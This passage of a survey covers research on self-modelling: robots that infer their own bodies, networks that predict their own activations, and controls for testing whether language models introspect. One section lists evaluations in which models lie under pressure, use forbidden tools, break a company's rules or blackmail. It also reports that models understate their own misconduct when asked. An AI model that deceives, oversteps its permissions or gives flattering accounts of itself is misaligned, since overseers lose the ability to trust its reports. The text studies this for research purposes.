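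Self-understanding matters more when tests are impossible. Schmidhuber points out that if a behaviour's value depends on everything that happens in the rest of a machine's lifetime, trying it takes up all of that time, so the machine can test only one option. He used proofs to judge options without trying them. Koch notes that software has an advantage over people because it can test a change on a copy of itself in an isolated environment. But a short test on a copy can miss harm that appears only later, such as a gradual loss of the ability to find good edits.

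Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes agents that would consult an explicit record of their abilities and limits when deciding how to change themselves. Estimates of ability would come from benchmark results rather than directly from the language model's opinion of itself. Yang has not reported an implementation. Even if the record were accurate, researchers would have to check that it affected the agent's edits, for instance by changing an entry and seeing whether the agent chose to fix something else.

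## What do robots and small networks learn from predicting themselves?

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, which can take a long time, and a bad fall could break it. With a model of its own body, it can make most of those attempts in simulation.

### A robot that inferred its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and could sense the tilt of its body. Its software could simulate many arrangements of eight limbs, but had no information about which arrangement was the real one. The robot repeated a cycle:

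1. It performed an action, at first a random one, and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It generated 15 candidate models of its body to explain the data so far.
3. It searched for an action on which the candidates' predictions disagreed as much as possible.
4. It performed that action and used the result to improve the candidates.

Suppose one candidate model places a certain leg at the front of the body and another places it at the side. If the robot pushes down with that leg, the first model predicts that the body will tip backwards and the second predicts that it will tip sideways. The result will be evidence against at least one of them.

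After 16 cycles, the robot used its best model to search for a way to walk. In 30 trials, it found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times. When it chose its 16 actions at random, with a similar amount of computation, it succeeded seven or eight times.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot estimated the new length of the leg with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with about 5 cm when it chose actions at random. It then found a different way to walk. The software treated the arrangement of limbs as fixed, so the robot could detect a shortened leg but not one attached in a different place.

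The robot could not compare its candidate self-models with its actual body, but it could compare them with one another. When the candidates agreed more closely, they tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.43), so their agreement gave a rough indication of how reliable the robot's self-model was.

### Body models learned by neural networks

Later robots replaced these stick-figure simulations with neural networks. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes an arm with four joints, built by Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson, that recorded about 1,000 random movements. After less than 35 hours of training, its self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm could then pick up objects and put them in a container with 100% success if it corrected its position between steps, and 44% success without any feedback.

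Many early models predicted only one thing, such as the position of the gripper, and that is not enough information to keep the elbow from hitting a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to model the whole arm. Given the joint angles and a point in space, the network outputs the distance from that point to the robot's surface. A planning program can use these distances to check whether a movement would make any part of the arm hit an obstacle. In simulation, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did.

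The same model could diagnose some kinds of damage. The researchers disconnected a motor, which left one joint stuck at 90°. The robot searched for the joint angles that best explained its observed shape and compared them with the commanded angles. One joint stayed at about 90° whatever the command, so its motor was probably broken. When the researchers attached a plastic stick to the arm, the angles matched the commands but the observed shape did not match the model's prediction, which suggested that the body itself had changed. After 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training, the model was accurate again.

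The researchers also reused the part of this model that processes joint angles for a new task, training a small addition to predict the gripper's position. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design trained from scratch.

*On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) compared robots that learned a behaviour directly from data with robots that first used the data to learn a self-model. The advantage of a self-model grew in proportion to the robot's complexity.

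### What a camera can miss

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes the Columbia robot that learned by watching itself with one ordinary camera, rather than the five depth cameras that Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues needed. Hu, Lin and Lipson collected 12,000 small images of an arm with four joints, each paired with the joint angles. The network predicted which points in space the arm occupied, and training compared the resulting silhouette with the camera image. The finished model took up only 333 KB.

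Such models depend on clear images. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and visual noise made existing systems worse at predicting a robot's shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. They restored most of the performance by cleaning up the images without losing the robot's outline and by separating the robot from its background.

A model can produce clear images of a robot arm and still mispredict the arm's position. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joints' axes. The models scored only 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image quality, but one mispredicted the position of the arm's tip by 34.2 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

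The models' calculations did not reveal the problem either. When a program searched for joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted that the arm would end up within about 0.03 mm of it. When the simulated arm made the movements, it missed by an average of 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one. A self-model can be internally consistent and still be wrong, so Chen and Tan recommend testing it against independent measurements of where the robot goes.

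### Which body is mine?

A robot that learns from a camera also needs to know which of the bodies in view is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a humanoid with 29 joints to work this out without labels. Other software outlined two bodies in each image. One of these outlines must match the robot's joint angles at that moment, whereas outlines from other moments usually will not. The researchers trained a network to match joint angles with images from the same moment. To do this well, the network had to learn to favour the outline that changed with the joints.

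The network chose the right body more than 99.5% of the time, both in real scenes with a person and in simulated scenes with an identical robot, where it could not have relied on the difference between a robot and a human. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on the task, scored between 43% and 63% when given the scene and the joint angles.

The robot then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a 3D model of its body. This worked almost as well as training on perfectly labelled outlines. When the researchers swapped some of the outlines, the model included a faint second body where the other figure stood.

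Using the model, the real robot reached a small light in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach through a hole in a board, 10 of 14 planned movements succeeded. The model covers only shape and position, so the robot needed external support when it imitated a person's whole-body movements.

The best of these models do well by the working standard for self-understanding, at least for the body. They are accurate and specific to one robot, they change when new observations show damage, and they are useful for tasks they were not trained on. But the training task was explicitly to model the body, and an engineer with the same camera images and joint readings could have built the same model. The models also contain no information about the networks that produce them or how those networks were trained, such as whether the learning rate changed halfway through.

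### Networks that predict their own activations

Researchers have also trained networks to predict what is happening inside themselves. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs of objects, and tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some networks also had to output predictions of the activations in one or more of their own layers. The total loss was:

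```
L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ (â_i − a_i)²
```

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, a_i is the actual value of one of the n activations and â_i is the network's prediction of it. The weights w_c and w_s determine how much each task matters.

Premakumar and colleagues tested whether the extra task made networks simpler. They first measured the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a weight close to zero has little effect.

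Their second measure, the real log canonical threshold, estimates how many weights effectively matter. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the threshold. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½.

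Before taking either measurement, Premakumar and colleagues removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that all the networks they compared had the same structure. Self-modelling reduced both measures of complexity on all three datasets. The threshold generally fell further when self-modelling had more weight in the loss. The researchers plotted these reductions but did not give numerical values.

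Accuracy changed little. It rose slightly on film reviews, but the smallest digit-recognition networks failed to learn their main task when self-modelling had too much weight.

### Did the networks learn about themselves?

Premakumar and colleagues think the networks learned to make themselves easier to predict. Training can reduce the second term of the loss by improving the predictions â, but also by changing the activations a so that they are easier to predict.

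This explanation is plausible, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a network made half of the units in a layer output zero for every image, it could predict those units perfectly by always guessing zero. This would also explain both measurements. The weights leading out of those units would not affect the classification, so training would leave them at their small starting values, and changing them would not raise the loss. The network would be simpler and its predictions would be accurate, but they would contain almost no information.

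The digit-recognition networks could take another shortcut by copying each activation straight to an output, because the output layer receives its input from the same layer it has to predict. The researchers have since reported that training did not settle on an exact copy, but even an approximate copy requires no information about what produces the activations or what they do.

To show that self-prediction matters, an experimenter would need to compare it with ordinary regularisation, meaning changes to training that favour simpler networks. Common methods include penalties for large weights and for large activations. If a network always predicts that its activations are zero, the self-modelling term becomes (w_s / n) · Σ a_i², which is a penalty for large activations. The experiment would therefore need to test whether self-modelling simplifies a network in some way that this penalty does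 not.

Premakumar and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they did train the photograph classifiers on randomly rotated, shifted and flipped images, a standard form of regularisation. Self-modelling still reduced complexity. It therefore had an effect beyond that of varying the images, though a penalty on activations might have had the same effect. Another useful control would be a matched task in which a network predicts the activations of a *different* network on the same images.

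### Attention schema theory

The idea for this experiment came from neuroscience. Signals compete for the brain's limited processing resources, and attention is the process by which some of them win. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls attention better by using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. They compare this with the body schema, the brain's rough model of the body. They also suggest that the content of the attention schema leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience.

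Michael Graziano, an author of the activation-prediction study, also helped to test the attention schema theory in neural networks. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the attention mechanism found in transformers, which determines how strongly each part of an input influences the processing of the others. Some of their networks had an attention schema, meaning they had to predict their own attention as well as classify images. This prediction made up 5% of the loss.

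The researchers recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of them. They then trained part of another network, the receiver, to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The schema made a much bigger difference in the sender than in the receiver. As in the activation-prediction study, it seems mainly to have made networks easier to predict.

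In another experiment, pairs of networks took turns colouring in a picture. They earned a joint reward for colouring new pixels and lost some of it when both chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while its partner remained cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema was easier to predict but not particularly good at predicting.

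When the networks were retrained to classify new kinds of images, those with a schema did no better than those without one. The schema's benefit was therefore specific to tasks involving attention, and didn't come simply from the networks having more parts.

However, the extra parts both predicted attention and changed it, by setting some of the attention scores to zero. Sparser patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones even if the network cannot predict them. A better control would keep all the extra parts and remove only the 5% of the loss that rewarded prediction.

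### When a network can use what it predicts

A network can minimize a self-prediction loss without using the predictions. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested this with agents that had to find food and avoid predators. One added module predicted the agent's own activations five steps ahead, and others estimated its confidence and its sense of how much time had passed. Over 20 training runs, these agents did no better than agents without the modules or with modules trained on random targets. The confidence estimates hardly varied, and changing the modules' outputs had almost no effect on the agents' behavior.

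Xie then connected the modules directly to the agents' decisions, so that the agents had to use them. These agents seemed to do better than those with the original modules, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and they were not significantly better than agents with no self-monitoring. Using the predictions may just have removed the harm the modules did when unused.

*From Prediction to Self* (2026) reports that a network keeps information about its own actions if its main task requires it. In one version of the experiment, the network's actions affected a signal it had to predict. In the other, the actions followed the same statistical pattern but did not affect the signal. An extra loss trained both versions to represent whether they were acting, and they reached 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy, respectively. After the researchers removed this loss and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps,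 accuracy was still 94.9% when actions affected the signal, but fell to 53.9% when they did not.

The paper's explanation is that useless information decays once nothing rewards it. But the networks' weights were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so training could not have erased anything. Perhaps the first network could still detect that it was acting because its actions changed what it observed.

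Another way to stop a network from making its task easier is to keep it from changing what it has to predict. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) used an artificial network with 24 components, whose roles he knew but hid from the learning program. The program disabled components one or two at a time and measured how much the output changed. It then trained a self-model to predict the effects of disabling combinations it had not tried.

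Testing components in pairs matters because one component can back up another. Suppose disabling component A changes the output by 0.01, disabling B also changes it by 0.01, and disabling both changes it by 0.30. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.28, which indicates that either component can compensate for the loss of the other. Testing them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

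As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the self-model's average error on untested combinations fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate comparison, when Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the components that produced them, the error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correct results. The self-model had therefore learned something about how these particular components worked together. It was good at finding backups but did not reliably find pairs of components that worked only in combination.

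Choosing changes with the self-model gave better results than choosing them at random, but not significantly better than remembering the effects of earlier tests. A method for choosing informative tests did no better than random testing, although it had done better in Bongard's robot. The network did not learn about itself in the ordinary sense, because a separate program ran the tests and fitted the self-model, and anyone with the same test results could have fitted it equally well.

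When researchers train a language model to detect injected concepts, they choose what it has to report, so it cannot succeed just by becoming simpler.

A task can also reward self-monitoring without requiring a network to predict or report anything about itself. In 2022 Yamato and colleagues evolved small networks on a memory test adapted from animal research, in which a network could decline to be tested. A network that declines when its memory is poor avoids mistakes, so selection can favour networks that monitor their memories. Several of the evolved networks behaved as if they did this, and the one the researchers analysed in detail based its choice on the state of its own memory. Such a network has information about itself because that information helps with a single decision, and it might not help in any other task.

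## How can self-knowledge be told apart from a good guess?

A correct self-report is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a language model can also produce one from general knowledge of AI assistants, a cue in the question or a statement it learned in training.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. They asked four models to write either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and no better than chance.

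Song, Lederman and colleagues compare this kind of self-report to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

### Five controls

The most common control is to have a second model predict the first model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained both models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, the difference is its own-model advantage. This control excludes explanations that rely on evidence both models have, such as cues in the question or general knowledge of AI assistants. Binder and colleagues found no own-model advantage when models predicted whether hints would sway their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for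 two small models, each of which learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

A model can also predict itself better than it predicts other models because models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared 21 models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and checked its answers against the probabilities that each of the 21 models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar. After they accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model.

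Some positive results lack a comparison with similar models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that gave the same answers, even when those models are stronger. But all the other models came from different families, so the advantage could be due to similarity rather than self-knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models explained their own internal features better than other models did, and that explainers did better the more similar they were to the model they explained. Lindsey interprets a model's advantage in explaining itself as a result of its access to the concepts it has learned, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

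In a second control, researchers ask the model the same question about AI agents in general. If this answer predicts the model's behaviour as well as its answer about itself does, the answer about itself may come from a general picture of AI assistants. However, the two answers could also predict equally well because the model answered the general question by working out what it would do itself.

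To test whether cues in the question could explain a language model's success, researchers can train a simple predictor that receives only the input. If the predictor does as well as the language model, the task does not require self-knowledge, although the model might still have used some.

Another control changes the supposed cause of a self-report while keeping the input text the same. If a model reports a preference by retrieving a sentence it was taught, changing only the preference should leave the report unchanged. Concept injection is one such control, but a correct report could still come from sensitivity to anything unusual. Some models also report injected thoughts when the prompt is strange but nothing has been injected.

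Finally, researchers who train a model to describe itself need to measure its behaviour again afterwards, because the training can change that behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found. Without new measurements, researchers may credit the model with self-knowledge when it is describing how it behaved before training.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two conditions that a test must meet to show introspection in a strong sense.

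The first requirement is privileged access, which means that the model must use information about its internal state that the input does not reveal. A network's activations normally depend only on its input and its weights, so an outsider with a copy of the weights could calculate all of them. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

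The second condition is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing, such as whether its answer was a guess. A first-order representation is about the task, such as whether a film review is positive. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its activations for everything it does, including classifying film reviews, which is not considered introspection.

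Suppose a network has a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever its activations are unusually large. The output might be reliable and have a cause inside the network, but the rule could work just like one that detects a picture of a cat, without representing the activations as the network's own. The same applies to a model that predicts its answer to a question by answering it internally. Singh and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first condition, but not the second.

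They have no direct test for second-order computation and acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding how cautiously to answer. It should also be possible to separate the signal from its usual cue, for example by making the activations large without tampering with them.

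This standard is stricter than accurate self-modelling requires. A model with no second-order representation could still predict its mistakes by privately attempting each question, then use those predictions to decide when to ask for help. The first condition is harder to drop, because the reports of a model that fails it may contain only what anyone could infer from the question.

### Labels made from hidden states

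Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, designed an experiment that seemed to require information about internal states. They gave language models short descriptions of moral and immoral actions and recorded the hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer. They then trained a classifier on these hidden states to separate the two kinds of action, and used its output to label each description 0 or 1. A model saw a series of labelled descriptions and had to predict the label of a new one. Its accuracy improved as it saw more examples, and the researchers argued that accurate prediction required it to monitor its own activations.

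But a model could also notice that the sentences labelled 1 describe good behaviour. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The new classifier still assigned labels using the model's hidden states, but the labels no longer corresponded to morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

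Li, Xiong and colleagues had also used labels with no obvious meaning, based on the directions in which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues tried to predict the labels for the first of these directions with a simple classifier that was given only the model's initial representation of each word, before any layer had processed it. With the same number of examples, this classifier did at least as well as the language models.

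These results undermine the original evidence, but they don't prove that the models lack access to their hidden states. A model with such access might still fail to learn an arbitrary pattern from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the experiment could meet the first condition.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they tested models on conflicting beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the hidden states encoded "Paris" and "Rome", sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for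 the contradicting one. A simple classifier that saw only word pairs such as "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. The classifier had 450 training examples and the language model had 30, so this is not a fair comparison of skill, but it does show that much of the information needed to predict the levels is in the words themselves.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the model's hidden state directly. They added a representation of the contradicting answer without changing the text, and the model's reports shifted. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model was guessing from its representation of "Rome", changing that representation would change the guess too. To distinguish self-knowledge from guessing, an intervention therefore has to change the supposed internal cause without changing the cue the model could guess from.

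Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether models can control their hidden states, but a model could produce a "moral" hidden state just by writing a kind sentence. In a related test, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) kept the text fixed by making the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score out of 100 and had to try to raise it, without being told what the score measured, such as how positive its hidden state was.

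In the middle layer that Aoki and colleagues plotted, hidden states became more positive whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, they found some significant effects of the feedback, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Learning from a single number over 50 turns may be difficult even for a system that can monitor itself, so these results are stronger evidence against the earlier demonstration than against the ability to self-monitor.

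### Nine evaluations of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar applied several of these controls together in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations:

- answering exam questions correctly
- abandoning correct answers when a user objects
- choosing an answer worth more points over one the model believes
- lying under pressure
- treating people differently by age, race or sex in decisions such as loans
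- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- handing such a customer over to a human
- taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in extreme scenarios

The study covered twelve models. Six were small or mid-sized, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted once with reasoning before answering and once without.

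Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects. For every condition, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour and compared the rate with predictions from fifteen methods. These methods included asking the model directly, giving it more information, testing it on similar invented scenarios, and using other models. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition also scored 0.

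Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measurements were noisy. A model that gives in on 4 of 20 questions could easily have a true rate of 10% or 30%. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They excluded cases in which noise outweighed the real differences between conditions. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and wrote down their main claims before testing them on the rest.

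The average correlations were:

| Information | Question about the model itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (AI agents in general) |
| The model's results in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 (another model reading the same results) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 (AI agents in general) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |
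| Other models' measured behaviour | not asked | +0.53 |

With the exact questions, the models reached only about 27% of the noise ceiling. Asking them about themselves instead of AI agents in general changed the correlation by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Any benefit from asking about the model itself is therefore likely very small.

The result for other models' answers is less clear, since averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

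To test whether models answered the general question by imagining themselves in the situation, Blandfort and Pawar also ran the six smaller models with the word "you" removed from the instructions before the final question. Given the exact test questions, the models scored +0.37 when asked about themselves and +0.38 when asked about AI agents in general. If models drew on self-knowledge when asked about themselves, those that gave a higher rate for themselves than for AI agents in general should have had higher actual rates than other models. Blandfort and Pawar found no such relationship.

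### The flattering bias

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations in which a high rate was harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

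Part of the reason may be that a model asked what it would do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict exactly 0%, while a model asked about AI agents in general is more likely to estimate a frequency. In the further test on smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly 0%, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

A less flattering answer is not always more accurate. One evaluation let models choose answers for points. When given only a description of it, models understated their own rate by 2 percentage points but overstated the rate for AI agents in general by 31. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was about the same for both questions, at 25 and 27 points. Blandfort and Pawar added their analysis of the flattering bias after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation more than their planned comparisons do.

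### Do larger models know themselves better?

Many of the more capable models behaved almost identically in every condition of the longer evaluations, which left nothing to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared larger and smaller models on the four evaluations with short exchanges. The larger models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher, and the confidence interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

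When given the exact questions, the larger models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32. But the larger models' predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the larger models' own behaviour. Reasoning before answering improved two of the three larger models' predictions about themselves and also their answers about AI agents in general. The most likely explanation is that more capable models are better at working out how an AI assistant would respond to a question.

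### Were the models asked in the wrong way?

A weak self-report could mean that a model has self-knowledge but the question failed to bring it out. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways around this:

- They repeated the questions and found that the answers were very consistent, so random variation could not explain the low scores.
- They asked which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour. This raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.22, mostly where models had simply denied that they would misbehave.
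- They gave models a list of behaviours and asked only how many they would do, so that no model had to admit to a particular one. The correlation was zero.
- They rewrote questions in slang and told models that such behaviour was common. This produced useful answers about forbidden tools from one model, but not from the others.

Telling models exactly how each behaviour was measured helped a little on exam questions, but on questions about misconduct it often made them deny more. Showing them the exact test questions had helped, so the useful information seems to have been in the questions.

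Some self-knowledge may still have gone unnoticed. When asked about giving in to users, some models consistently rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they were weakest. Their predictions became more accurate when reversed, so the answers contained information that is lost if they are taken at face value. Blandfort and Pawar also acknowledge they could not fully distinguish a model that doesn't know from one that misreports what it knows.

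### Was there anything to know?

Another possible explanation is that the models behaved so similarly that there was little to know about any one of them in particular. To measure how similar they were, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's behaviour with the average of the others. If the correlation is r and the noise ceiling is c, the share of the behaviour specific to that model is 1 − (r/c)². With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, for example, this share is 0.56.

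On exam questions it was only about 0.04, because most models found the same subjects difficult, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means very little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 0.97. Self-reports scored +0.01 there, and +0.11 when the models also saw the opening of each conversation. But that test had only seven conditions, and predicting a long conversation from its opening is difficult even for a system that knows itself well.

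The evaluation of demographic bias is more informative. It had 33 conditions, and about three-quarters of the predictable variation was specific to the model. The models were also given all the information they needed to predict their decisions. Their self-reports scored −0.11 when based on a description and +0.26 when based on the exact questions, which was the same score as when they answered about AI agents in general.

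Their predictions on this evaluation contained some information that other models' behaviour did not. After the researchers accounted for that behaviour, the remaining correlation was +0.15. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but a model could also produce this correlation by noticing something in the questions that affected its own behaviour more than other models'.

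## Does training a model on its own behaviour teach it about itself?

Without special training, language models asked about themselves mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so researchers have tried rewarding this directly. They record how a model behaves, turn the record into questions and answers, and fine-tune the model on them.

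### Predicting the next answer

*Looking Inward* reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Binder and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and recorded its answer, for example Togo. They then trained the model to predict the second character of its answer to that prompt, in this case "o". For other prompts, the model had to predict whether it would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

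The questions were about a property of the answer because a model could predict the whole answer just by answering the prompt. The model also had to make its prediction without writing anything first, because otherwise it could have written "Togo" and read off the second letter.

Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. A model might train on sequences of countries and colours, then be tested on sequences of animals. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Meta's Llama 70B. Before training, the models had done about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question.

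To test for an own-model advantage, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama 70B, so Llama's advantage in predicting itself did not come from greater general ability. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

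The trained models also had information that was missing from their training examples. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. The training examples recorded only the model's most likely answer, so they would contain the "a" but not the 70%. On animal sequences, training still brought the probabilities that Llama gave much closer to its actual frequencies, reducing the average error from 23.0 to 8.7. The error was 21.3 when one model learned to predict the other. Across other types of question, the improvement was clearer for GPT-4o than for Llama.

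### Changing the behaviour on purpose

A model could have memorised fixed facts about itself, in which case its reports would go out of date when its behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about GPT-4o's behaviour.

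On new prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions of its own answer matched the new one 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The difference was largest for questions about ethical choices, where its predictions matched the new answer 76% of the time and the old one 24%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and "u" in its later ones. Fine-tuning that changed the model's answers would then automatically change its predictions, because the same weights produce both. This explanation fits the results well, but Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to confirm it.

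If a model predicts its behaviour by simulating itself, the process it describes causes its predictions, which would not be true if it only recalled a stored fact. But a model can simulate itself without representing anything about its own processing. A nearly identical model should also predict its behaviour almost as well as the model itself can. The experiment compared models that differed considerably, so it does not answer the objection that models predict similar models better.

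### Long answers and related tasks

Self-prediction worked only a short way ahead. After training, Llama correctly predicted the first word of its answer 67.3% of the time, the second word 12.2% and the third 6.1%. This drop would be expected if the model predicts by simulating itself, because it produces one word at a time and has to work out the first two words without writing them down before it can predict the third.

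Most models failed at questions that depended on a whole response, such as what they would call the main character of a story, how many words they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct.

The training did not reliably improve the models' performance on related tasks either, except on one that resembled the training. Binder and colleagues tested the models on a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their situation, and on a game in which copies of a model must choose the same answer without communicating.

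In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models. They then asked each model how often it would show certain behaviours, such as giving in to a user who wrongly corrects it, and compared the predicted rates with the actual ones.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting its next answer | Correlation between predicted and actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
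| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting a single answer but learned almost nothing about their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. A model starts to compute its answer when it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to its prediction. But a model that gives in to 30% of users does not compute that figure during any one conversation. Training can therefore only add it as a separate fact, which will not help the model predict its other behaviours. They have not tested this explanation by examining a model's internal computations.

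### Nine types of question

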